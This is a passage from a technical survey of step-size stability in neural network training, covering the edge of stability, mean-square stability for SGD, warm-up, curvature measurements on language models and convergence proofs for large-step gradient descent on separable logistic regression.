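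These bounds may not apply to networks of ordinary width. Polaczyk and Cyranka describe their experiment as far from lazy training, so the agreement with 1/‖H∞‖ above could be partly luck. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that practical training often leaves the region around the starting weights that their theorems cover. They tracked the loss while training VGG-19, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.1. The gradient stayed large enough, and following it kept lowering the loss, but none of their theorems explains why this worked at that learning rate.

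Lazy networks also lack much of what makes neural networks useful, because they behave like linear models with fixed features and cannot learn new ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that a three-layer residual network can efficiently learn some functions that no such linear model can. H∞ depends only on the inputs, so the permitted step size is the same for meaningful and random labels, and the theorems guarantee a perfect fit to either.

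The main limitation of this analysis for step sizes is that it covers lazy networks, whose curvature hardly changes during training. The largest eigenvalue of H(k) stays close to ‖H∞‖, so a step size that is safe at the start remains safe throughout. If the weights move far enough for many units to switch on or off, or for the outgoing weights to grow, H(k) can drift away from H∞, and 2/‖H∞‖ is then the stability threshold only for the first few steps.

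## Stability limits and measurements of curvature during training

The bounds derived so far are sufficient conditions, so a step size η below the bound is safe, but a larger one may also work. Finding the step sizes that are certain to fail shows how much larger η could be. These can be determined exactly for a quadratic loss, and most smooth losses are nearly quadratic close to a minimum.

### Stability at a minimum

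By the quadratic threshold, full-batch gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, except from rare starting points.

A step size too large for one minimum may only change where training ends. On the two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², for example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 is stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η = 20. It can settle at (4, 0.25), where the sharpness is about 16, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 100.

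With SGD, each batch has its own curvature, so the factor that multiplies the error changes from step to step. The average error still shrinks whenever η is below 2 divided by the sharpness, but this is weak evidence of stability because large positive and negative errors cancel in the average. Wu, Ma and E therefore proposed studying stability in expectation in 2018, and Cohen and colleagues describe their criterion as sufficient but not necessary. The usual requirement is now mean-square stability, meaning that the expected squared error stays bounded.

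With a single weight, the condition takes one line. Let the curvature of a random example have mean λ and variance v, so that the curvature of a batch of b independent examples has variance v/b. One step multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/b, which is below 1 exactly when

η < 2λ / (λ² + v/b).

For example, suppose one example in ten has curvature 200 and the rest have zero curvature. The mean curvature is then 20 and the variance is 3,600. The largest stable η is 0.01 for batches of one, 0.053 for batches of ten and 0.092 for batches of a hundred, compared with 0.1 for full-batch descent. At b = 1 the limit equals 2/200, which is the limit for the steep examples alone. If the best weight differs between examples, the resulting noise raises the level at which the error settles but doesn't change the stability limit.

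Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derive the necessary and sufficient condition for stability with any number of weights. Their threshold never falls as the batch grows, and it is very close to the full-batch threshold even at moderate batch sizes. They explain this with an equivalent process that takes either a full-batch step or a single-example step at each iteration. In the one-weight case, the single-example step has probability 1/b, where b is the batch size.

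Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, restate the result as two limits, the full-batch limit on η and a limit on η/b that depends on how much the curvature varies between examples. They also show that mean-square stability can be too strict a requirement. If η = 1 and two equally likely batches have curvatures 1 and 3, each step multiplies the error by 0 or −2. The expected squared error doubles at every step, but in any actual run the error becomes exactly zero the first time SGD draws the batch with curvature 1.

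### The exact limit for a linear neuron

*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) solves one case completely. The model is w·x with d weights, the inputs are Gaussian, and the targets are the outputs of a second linear neuron with weights w*, plus noise. SGD uses a new example at every step and minimises the squared error without the factor ½.

Suppose first that the inputs are isotropic, with independent coordinates of variance 1, and write e for w − w*. A step changes e by −2η(e·x)x, apart from the noise. Averaging over x, the expected squared length of e is multiplied by

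1 − 4η + 4η²(d + 2).

The term −4η is the progress towards w*. The last term is the overshoot, and it contains d + 2 because the mean of ‖x‖²(e·x)² is (d + 2)‖e‖² for Gaussian inputs. The product is below 1 exactly when η < 1/(d + 2). For d = 784 the limit is about 0.0013, whereas full-batch descent on the same loss is stable up to η = 1. With the factor ½ in the loss, both limits double. The gap comes from noise in single-example gradients, as it did for the single ReLU unit in the previous section.

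For inputs with covariance matrix C, the critical step size lies between

1/(Tr C + 2‖C‖) and 1/Tr C.

Here Tr C is the mean squared length of an input, and ‖C‖ is the largest eigenvalue of C. The ratio Tr C / ‖C‖ is the effective rank, which is d for isotropic inputs but can be much smaller for other inputs. The table shows three cases with d = 1,000 and a largest variance of 1.

| Variance in direction i | Effective rank | Critical η for SGD | Full-batch limit |
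|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1/i | 7.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 1/i² | 1.6 | 0.306 | 1 |

So the number of weights does not determine the limit by itself. Adding inputs with little variance hardly lowers the critical step, though SGD learns their weights very slowly. In the last row, the slowest part of the error takes at least 400,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

Averaging the gradient over b examples raises the critical step for isotropic inputs to b/(d + b + 1). At d = 784, it is 0.14 for a batch of 128, 0.5 for 784 and 0.93 for 10,000. In general, the critical step grows in proportion to b until b is comparable to the effective rank, then levels off at the full-batch value. In the isotropic case, larger batches do not reduce the number of examples needed, because the faster progress per step only makes up for the extra examples.

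Stability also does not guarantee accuracy. With isotropic inputs, the excess squared error at the end of training is ηd/(1 − η(d + 2)) times the noise variance. At half the critical step, the excess is about equal to the noise variance, so the squared prediction error is about twice the noise variance. At a tenth of the critical step, the excess is 0.11 times the noise variance.

Valeyre notes that the stability condition matches one that engineers derived for adaptive filters in the 1980s, and suggests applying it to wide networks through the trace of their kernel. This agrees with the previous section's calculation for wide ReLU networks, where SGD with batches of one is safe up to η = 4 for the loss with the factor ½. The gradient of each prediction there has squared length ½, so the limit is 2/½ = 4. The limit is exact in that linear model, because above 4 every nonzero residual moves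 the weights further from the solution.

### Sharpness in full-batch training

The linear neuron has a fixed curvature. Cohen and colleagues measured how the curvature of real networks changes during full-batch training. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At η = 2/600, a step size small enough that the sharpness stayed below the threshold, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening.

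At η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activations, in deep linear networks and in a small transformer. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding threshold, (2 + 2β)/η. Matching values appear in later papers, including *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022), *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026). The table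 lists one full-batch run from each paper.

| Source | Network, trained on CIFAR-10 or part of it | η | 2/η | Measured sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Two hidden layers, tanh | 0.01 | 200 | Rises to 200, then stays at or just above it |
| Damian and colleagues | Fully connected | 0.02 | 100 | Reaches 100 after about 2,200 steps and hovers there |
| Cohen, Damian and colleagues | Vision transformer | 0.01 | 200 | Reaches 200 after about 2,900 steps and hovers there |
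| *The Origin of Edge of Stability* | Three layers, GELU | 0.5 | 4 | Levels off near 4 |

The sharpness in these runs differs by a factor of 50, in line with the difference in step size. Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports a causal link. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until it reached the new threshold of 300.

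The sharpness does not always reach 2/η or stay near it. It rises much less in wide networks, as lazy training would predict, and in shallow networks and on easy or small data sets. In these cases it may never reach 2/η at a reasonable step size. With cross-entropy, it often drops late in training because the loss's second derivative shrinks as the predictions become confident. Some ReLU networks start to oscillate when the sharpness is still slightly below 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the kinks in the ReLU function. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks can also converge after a period of high sharpness, but often end with a sharpness well below 2/η.

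### Why oscillation does not lead to divergence

A loss with two variables shows how training can avoid diverging when the step size starts above the threshold. Let F(z, s) = ½sz², a valley with its floor at z = 0 and curvature s in the z direction. The derivative with respect to s is ½z², which is positive on both sides of the floor, so every step lowers s as z jumps from one side to the other. At η = 0.1 the threshold for s is 20, and starting at z = 1 and s = 22 gives the following values.

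| Step | Distance from the floor | Curvature s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 21.4 | 58 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 19.8 | 110 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 0.8 |

The oscillation moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley. If the curvature had stayed at 22, the distance would have reached 38 by step 20 and kept growing.

Damian and colleagues show that this happens on general losses, and call it self-stabilisation. Write S for the sharpness, y for the amount by which it exceeds 2/η, and z for the displacement along the steepest direction. A third-order expansion of the loss gives approximately

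z ← −(1 + ηy)z and y ← y + η(p − qz²/2),

where p = −∇F·∇S and q = ‖∇S‖². The number p is positive if moving downhill on the loss also increases the sharpness.

While z is small, the sharpness rises by ηp per step. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and z grows exponentially, changing sign at every step. When z² exceeds 2p/q, the q term outweighs p and the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, z shrinks and the cycle can begin again. The usual second-order analysis leaves out the q term, so it predicts divergence.

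The oscillation adds about z²/η to the loss, which explains the jumps, but it does not stop progress in the many other directions. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at most 2/η. The loss falls steadily along that path, and over long stretches this decrease outweighs the oscillation, whose size is limited.

Their theorem covers a limited number of steps and only one unstable direction, so it does not prove that training converges. Its predictions closely matched the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The weakest part of the explanation is its assumption that p is positive. Why the sharpness of neural networks tends to rise is still not fully understood. *Self-Stabilization* leaves the question open, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*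 (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows the rise.

### The path without the oscillation

When several directions become unstable together, the oscillations interact and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid following them by averaging over time. The average of z is zero, but the average of z² is not, so the averaged weights move according to

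dθ/dt = −η(∇F + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the mean of z². They call this path the central flow. Below the threshold there is no oscillation, and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, the sharpness has to stay at 2/η, and only σ² = 2p/q achieves this. With several unstable directions, a matrix of variances takes the place of σ².

The formula also shows why the loss falls. Substituting σ² gives a rate of decrease of η(‖∇F‖² − p²/q), which cannot be negative because p² is at most q‖∇F‖². The measured loss is the loss on the central flow, which falls steadily, plus a fluctuating contribution from the oscillation.

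For the vision transformer in the table, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout, whereas its distance from gradient flow kept growing after the sharpness reached 200. The predicted variance of the oscillation also matched the measured variance. The derivation covers only full-batch training and is informal, so the evidence for it is the accuracy of such predictions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive similar flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and conclude that RMSProp moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

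### Which curvature sets the limit

A step-size condition needs a value for the curvature, and the limit it gives depends heavily on which value is used. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 along gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent with η = 0.16 reached 99% accuracy in 329 steps.

| Curvature used | Sharpness | 2 divided by the sharpness |
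|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.3 | 0.32 |
| Peak along gradient flow | 2,227.6 | 0.0009 |
| At the edge of stability with η = 0.16 | 12.5 | 0.16 |

A proof that requires the step size to be stable everywhere along gradient flow would allow a step size of at most 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, 50 times as many as at 0.16. But gradient descent at 0.16 never reaches the sharp regions that make this limit so small. The initial sharpness gives a more realistic limit here, but it does not guarantee stability later, because the sharpness still rises to the stability threshold.

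The last row is circular because the sharpness of 12.5 results from choosing η = 0.16. At half the step size, it could rise to 25. The training path therefore has no fixed smoothness constant L from which to compute η in advance. The descent inequality guarantees progress only while the sharpness is below 2/η, so proofs that cover training at the edge of stability need a different argument.

Adjusting η to the current sharpness can slow training. Cohen and colleagues tried the classical rule of setting η to 1 divided by the sharpness at every step, which guarantees that the loss falls each time. Training was much faster with a constant η equal to 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the loss often increased.

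All this applies to losses whose curvature training can reduce. Even for these losses, a step that is too large may make the oscillation grow too fast for the curvature to fall in time, and this risk is greatest at the start of training.

### Large first steps and warm-up

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied training with η above the threshold from the first step. They found three phases, which depend on η and the initial curvature λ₀. When η is below 2/λ₀, a wide network trains like a linear model. When η is somewhat above 2/λ₀, the loss first rises and the weights then move to a flatter region, where training converges. They call this the catapult effect. At still larger η, training diverges.

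A linear network with one hidden layer of width m shows where the upper limit comes from. Let its output be f = u·v/√m, with target 0 and loss ½f², and let λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m. One step of gradient descent gives

f ← f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) and λ ← λ − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηλ).

In a wide network, f²/m is tiny at first, so λ barely changes and f grows whenever ηλ exceeds 2. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, f reaches order √m after order log m steps, and the curvature then begins to change noticeably. If η is below 4/λ₀, the factor 4 − ηλ is positive and λ falls until the step is stable. If η is above 4/λ₀, λ grows together with f.

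For ReLU networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues conjecture a maximum step size of about 12/λ₀, six times the initial threshold of 2/λ₀, and their experiments agree in many cases. The two-weight loss started at (2, 2) also converged at step sizes above its initial threshold, up to almost four times as large.

The same mechanism can explain warm-up, which means starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually. Suppose the initial sharpness is 200 and the intended step size is 0.1, which requires a sharpness of about 20. Starting at 0.1 would make the step 20/λ₀, beyond even the conjectured limit for ReLU networks. If η instead rises slowly from 0.01, each increase puts it only slightly above the current threshold. A small oscillation then lowers the sharpness a little, allowing the next increase. According to Damian and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues had already found in experiments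 that warm-up allows larger learning rates, and self-stabilisation is a plausible explanation.

On this account, warm-up should matter most for networks that start with high sharpness. Cohen and colleagues observed that in some networks with batch normalisation and squared loss, sharpness starts high and drops steeply as soon as training begins. Keeping the step size small until that drop would be useful even without oscillation. The VGG network above, with an initial sharpness of 6.3, would not have needed warm-up to be stable at η = 0.16.

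### The edge with random batches

With SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually stays below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Variation between batches also lowers the stability limit, so the lower sharpness is not evidence of a safety margin.

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) propose measuring a different quantity, batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In their experiments, batch sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there. They also prove that if it exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the batch gradients grow exponentially for a while, even if the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η.

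The two measures differ in the earlier one-weight example. Its full-batch sharpness is 20, but its batch sharpness with batches of one is 200, because only the examples with curvature 200 produce any gradient. The limit of 0.01 from the mean-square calculation equals 2/200. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation of why the full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η under SGD, which Andreyev and Beneventano had left open.

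Momentum raises the largest stable sharpness in full-batch training but lowers it when batches are small. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) derives a threshold of 2(1 − β)/η when batch noise dominates. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit is 380 with full batches and 20 with very small ones. With very small batches, SGD with momentum is about as stable as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β). Dividing the step size by 1 − β therefore accounts for momentum's effect on both speed and stability, whereas in full-batch training it accounts only for the effect on speed.

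### Measurements on language models

Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so its stability limit depends on the curvature of the loss after a matching rescaling of the weights. Two groups tested in 2026 whether language models train near this limit. Both took saved checkpoints, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, held Adam's rescaling fixed and ran the optimiser on the approximation at several learning rates. If training is at the limit, these runs should diverge at a learning rate slightly larger than the one used in training.

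Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At many checkpoints, the estimated stability limit was close to the actual learning rate. In one example, the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

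They first had to remove another source of divergence, which was that the loss curved downwards in some directions. On a quadratic, training diverges along those directions at any positive step size. After warm-up, the strongest downward curvature was at most a tenth of the strongest upward curvature, and a small added penalty cancelled it. Real training remained stable despite this curvature, so the quadratic approximation is too pessimistic in a second way.

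The two groups disagree about small batch sizes. Cai and colleagues found that training was at the edge much of the time at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024. At smaller batch sizes, the approximation stayed stable after the early phase at every learning rate they tried. Meterez and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and varied both the learning rate and the batch size in their tests. They found all three runs within a factor of two of the edge. At a batch size of 1,024, stability depended mainly on the learning rate. At 1 and 64, it depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as the theory of mean-square stability predicts.

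Meterez and colleagues suggest that the tests by Cai and colleagues, which ran for at most 50 steps, were too short. Meterez and colleagues ran their own tests for a tenth of the training data, or about 4,600 steps at a batch size of 64. An error that grows by 0.1% per step grows by only 5% in 50 steps but almost a hundredfold in 4,600, which is a convincing reason why short tests could miss a slow instability. However, they had to remove the most extreme 1% of text sequences from the longer tests, because otherwise almost every setting diverged after a single spike. Some of their results also contradict mean-square stability, since halving both the learning rate and the batch size sometimes made a stable run unstable, so the theory is at best an approximation here.

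Training can also leave the edge when the learning rate decays, because the limit is at first well above the new rate. Cai and colleagues found that the curvature sometimes rose enough for training to return to the edge, but after a large enough cut, training did not return before the run ended. A peak learning rate of 0.04 was on average about ten times the estimated limit. The model still trained at this rate, but with a higher final loss than at lower rates, so the limit is not a strict maximum for these models.

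For other optimisers, the predicted edge can be far from the measured one. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports ratios of the measured edge to the predicted one from 0.79 to 21.07, depending on the optimiser and learning rate. It proposes a corrected formula, based on the steps the optimiser actually takes, that removes most of these differences.

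## Convergence proofs for steps above the stability threshold

Convergence proofs now cover every constant step size η for classification problems with the cross-entropy loss and linearly separable data, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. The proofs hold even for steps that make the loss oscillate, as it does at the edge of stability.

Logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier on two classes, is the simplest case. If one flips the sign of every input in one class, the classifier w is correct on example i when w·xᵢ is positive, and the mean loss is

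F(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)).

The inputs have length at most 1, and the data have margin γ if some unit vector w* satisfies w*·xᵢ ≥ γ for every i. Training starts at w = 0. Step sizes in this section look large partly because the inputs are this short. By the earlier conversion for longer inputs, η = 1,000 here corresponds to η = 0.33 for raw colour images with 3,072 values.

### How a step that is too large becomes stable

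Let qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(w·xᵢ)) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient is minus the average of qᵢxᵢ, and each example adds curvature of at most qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which is less than the example's own loss. Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) use this in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* to show that the sharpness never exceeds the smaller of ¼ and F(w). The bound of ¼ gives the classical limit η < 8. The bound of F(w) puts the stability threshold at 2/F(w) or higher, which grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so a step size that is unstable at the start of training can become stable later.

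Training must not diverge before then. The gradient of F is never longer than 1, so one step moves the weights by at most η, however wrong the predictions are. Because the data are separable, every example also pushes the weights partly in the direction of w*.

Two training examples are enough to show this. Let the inputs, after the sign flip, be (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.4), so that w* = (1, 0) and γ = 0.1. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 100 gives the following values.

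| Step | Weight along w* | Weight across w* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 9.9 | −7.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 25.0 | −2.7 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 27.5 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 32.5 | −1.4 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 0.6 | 0.030 |

The second weight swings back and forth while the first only grows. From step 6 on, the loss falls at every step. At η = 8, reaching a loss of 0.030 takes roughly 450 steps instead of ten.

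With the squared loss, gradient descent diverges at the same step size, η = 100. If both examples have the target 1, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −47.6, so ten steps multiply it by about 6 × 10¹⁶. The curvature of a linear model with squared loss is fixed and its gradient grows with the error, whereas with cross-entropy the curvature can fall and the gradient is bounded. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that large steps may also cause catastrophic oscillation with the exponential loss e^(−w·x), whose gradient has no upper limit on misclassified examples.

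### From 1/T to 1/T²

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem for full-batch gradient descent. Their proof follows the squared distance from the weights w to a fixed comparison point u = u₁ + u₂. One step changes this distance by

2η∇F·(u₁ − w) + η(2∇F·u₂ + η‖∇F‖²).

The term η²‖∇F‖² is the overshoot, which the descent inequality controls by keeping η small. Here u₂ = (η/2γ)w* cancels it instead. If G is the average of the qᵢ, then −∇F·w* is at least γG and ‖∇F‖² is at most G² ≤ G, so the second bracket is never positive. Convexity bounds the first term by 2η(F(u₁) − F(w)). Adding up t steps, with u₁ = w* log(γ²ηt)/γ, gives

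average loss over t steps ≤ (1 + log²(γ²ηt) + η²/4) / (γ²ηt).

For any fixed η, this tends to zero as t grows, so the loss must eventually drop to 1/η, and from then on it falls at every step. A sharper version of the argument tracks G instead of the loss and shows that, if η is at least N, the loss reaches 1/η within 60η/γ² steps. After t more steps the loss is of order 1/(γ²ηt), up to logarithmic factors.

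A larger η thus lengthens the guaranteed limit on the unstable phase and speeds up the stable one. With a budget of T steps, choosing

η = γ²T/120

leaves at least half of them for the stable phase, and the final loss is at most 480 log²(γ⁴T²)/(γ⁴T²). Doubling the budget then divides the bound by almost four, whereas at a fixed step it would only halve it. The budget has to be at least 120N/γ² (for N ≥ 3).

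With a constant step, this gain requires the unstable phase. For a data set of two examples much like those in the table, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the step is constant and the loss never rises, the loss after t steps is at least c/t, where c depends only on γ.

Fast convergence does not require an unstable start if the step can grow during training. Kale and colleagues set the step schedule in advance from γ and the starting point, and keep each step below 1 divided by the current loss. The loss never rises, and it falls faster than any power of 1/t. They also prove fast convergence for SGD with a step that adapts to the loss on each batch. The benefit therefore comes from matching the step to the curvature, which keeps shrinking. A large constant step is one way to do this, but it makes training unstable at first.

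### How long the unstable phase lasts

The limit of 60η/γ² steps assumes slow progress throughout the unstable phase. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) show that this cannot happen with two-dimensional data. The region of low loss is a wedge that widens along w*. Gradient descent can keep missing it only by jumping across it, and each such jump multiplies the progress along w* by at least 1 + γ². The first step covers at least ηγ/2 along w*, and the total cannot exceed order η/γ, so the bound on the number of jumps does not depend on η. The unstable phase lasts at most order N/γ + log(1/γ)/γ² steps, and Crawshaw and Liu construct data sets that need order N/γ + 1/γ². On 256 MNIST handwritten digits, they observed that the unstable phase did not lengthen as η grew exponentially.

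Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the same holds in every dimension. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproved this. For small margins, the worst-case length grows like (log η)^k, where k is the smaller of N − 2 and d − 2. In three or more dimensions, an example that contributes almost nothing to the gradient can become important again, and this can happen repeatedly.

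*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) gives an upper limit of C(log η)^p with explicit constants, so gradient descent with η = 1/ε reaches a loss of ε within C log^p(1/ε) steps. For N = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and inputs that span ten dimensions, the formulas give C = 7 × 10⁹ and p = 37, so the new limit is below the older 60η/γ² only when η exceeds about 10⁹².

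For a fixed data set, the length does stay bounded as η grows. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) explains why, for any number of classes. Dividing the weights by η and letting η tend to infinity turns gradient descent into a batch version of the perceptron, a 1950s classifier that updates its weights only on examples it misclassifies. The batch perceptron classifies every training example correctly within 4N/γ² + 1 steps, and gradient descent with a large enough η follows it closely until then. This does not contradict the result of Wen and colleagues, because their worst-case data set may change with η. How large η must be depends on how close the perceptron's choices between classes are along the way, which one cannot know without running it.

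These results also show that a tiny loss can mean little. Multiplying a perfect classifier's weights by a large enough number makes its loss arbitrarily small without changing any prediction, and a huge η has much the same effect.

### Two-layer networks

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, extend the result to networks of any width m. Their networks use the 1/m scaling and the step size mη from the first section, with the outgoing weights fixed at +1 or −1. The activation φ has to meet three conditions:

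- Its slope stays between some α > 0 and 1 in absolute value.
- The slope changes at a bounded rate.
- φ(z) differs from zφ′(z) by at most a constant κ.

The proof relies mainly on the first condition. If every unit always passes on at least a fraction α of its gradient, each example still pushes the network partly in a direction that improves its fit to all the others, as in the linear case. Plain ReLU violates the first two conditions because of its inactive units and its kink. GELU has no kink, but its slope also vanishes for very negative inputs. Adding a multiple of the identity to a smooth activation fixes the vanishing slope.

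Under these conditions, and with linearly separable data, a step proportional to T again gives a loss of order 1/T². On some data sets, a constant step small enough that the loss never rises again reduces it no faster than order 1/t. Cai, Wu and colleagues conjecture that their technical assumptions are unnecessary, and their experiments are consistent with this. A network with leaky softplus units, a smooth relative of ReLU, went through the same two phases on four points that no linear classifier can separate. A four-layer GELU network did too, on 6,000 images of aeroplanes and cars. Its loss oscillated at first with a step of 0.2 and fell steadily with 0.005, and the larger step gave better test accuracy.

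Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cover plain ReLU in a different theorem, which assumes lazy training. The theorem also allows data that only the network's starting features can separate. But larger steps move the weights further, so the width needed to keep training lazy grows at least as fast as η², where η is the step size. With η = 1,000 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a required width of more than 2 × 10²⁴ hidden units.

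### Random batches and the stable set

With SGD, the loss can rise even when η is small, simply because a batch is unrepresentative. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, therefore call training stable at some weights if the loss after the next step, averaged over all possible batches, is no higher than the current loss. For two classes and any η and batch size b, they prove that the smallest expected loss during the first t steps is at most

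(1 + log²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/b)²) / (γ²ηt).

This resembles the full-batch bound, but it promises only that the weights are good at some point, which need not be the end.

To say more, they define a stable set, which contains all weights whose loss is below a threshold. In the form that Emmanouilidis and colleagues give in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, the follow-up from November 2026, the threshold for γ ≤ 1 is the smallest of

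1/(16η(1 + 2N/(bγ²))), 1/(√2 Nη) and 1/N.

For η = 10, N = 1,000, b = 10 and γ = 0.1, the three values are 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Stability is therefore guaranteed only once the loss falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. For full-batch descent, the corresponding threshold is 1/η = 0.1, over 300,000 times higher. If the loss falls like 1/(γ²ηt), as it does in the stable phase of the linear model, reaching 3 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 32 million steps, or 320,000 passes through the 1,000 examples, which is longer than most people would train.

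Gradient noise accounts for only part of this. The factor 1 + 2N/(bγ²), which is 20,001 here, bounds the average squared length of a batch gradient relative to that of the full gradient. If a single example supplied the whole gradient, the ratio would be about 101. The remaining factor of about 200 allows for examples whose gradients almost cancel. Even with enormous batches, the second value would limit the threshold to 7.1 × 10⁻⁵. This limit comes from a step in the proof that keeps any prediction from changing by more than 1 in a single update.

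An unlucky batch can still push the weights out of the stable set. The June paper shows that the probability of leaving at the next step is at most of order exp(−b/(ηF^1.5)), where F is the current loss, so exits become very rare as the loss falls. It also shows that SGD returns within a bounded number of steps, with any desired confidence. These results did not rule out SGD repeatedly leaving and returning, which blocked a proof of the 1/T² rate.

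The November paper closes this gap. Within the stable set, the expected loss after one step is at most F − ηγ²F²/8, so the loss never rises on average. A non-negative quantity with this property reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. Emmanouilidis and colleagues therefore wait until the loss falls below a lower level, δ/3 times the threshold, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. From there, the chance that SGD ever leaves the stable set is at most δ/3. The theorem combines this with the chances of arriving late and of converging slowly. With probability at least 1 − δ, SGD reaches the lower level after some number of steps τ, stays in the stable set from then on, and has a loss of at most 24/(δγ²η(T − τ)) at step T. In the example with δ = 0.05, the lower level is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the proof guarantees arrival within 9 × 10¹³ steps.

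If η = cT for a small enough constant c and T is large enough, then at least half of the steps remain after τ and the final loss is at most 48/(δγ²cT²). This result resolves a question that Wu, Bartlett and colleagues left open, since their bounds for SGD showed no real benefit from large steps.

A version for two-layer networks needs a stronger condition on the activation when there are several classes. The activation's slope has to stay between some α > 1/(1 + γ) and 1, where γ is the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the slope has to stay between about 0.91 and 1, so the activation is almost a straight line.

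The experiments confirm the scaling but not the constants. Emmanouilidis and colleagues trained a linear model on 100 synthetic points with batches of 80, for 1,600 to 6,400 steps, with c between 0.0005 and 0.004. For the longer runs, the final loss fell roughly like 1/T². But for this dataset size and batch size, their formulas allow c to be at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and require at least 1.7 million steps, even with the most favourable margin and no required confidence level. The two-layer experiment used 2,000 images, already converted to features by a pretrained network, with the activation 0.95z + 0.05 tanh(z) and η up to 20,480. Because this activation is nearly linear, the network behaves much like a linear classifier trained with step size η, so the run provides little evidence about networks that have to learn their own features.

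### Data that no classifier separates

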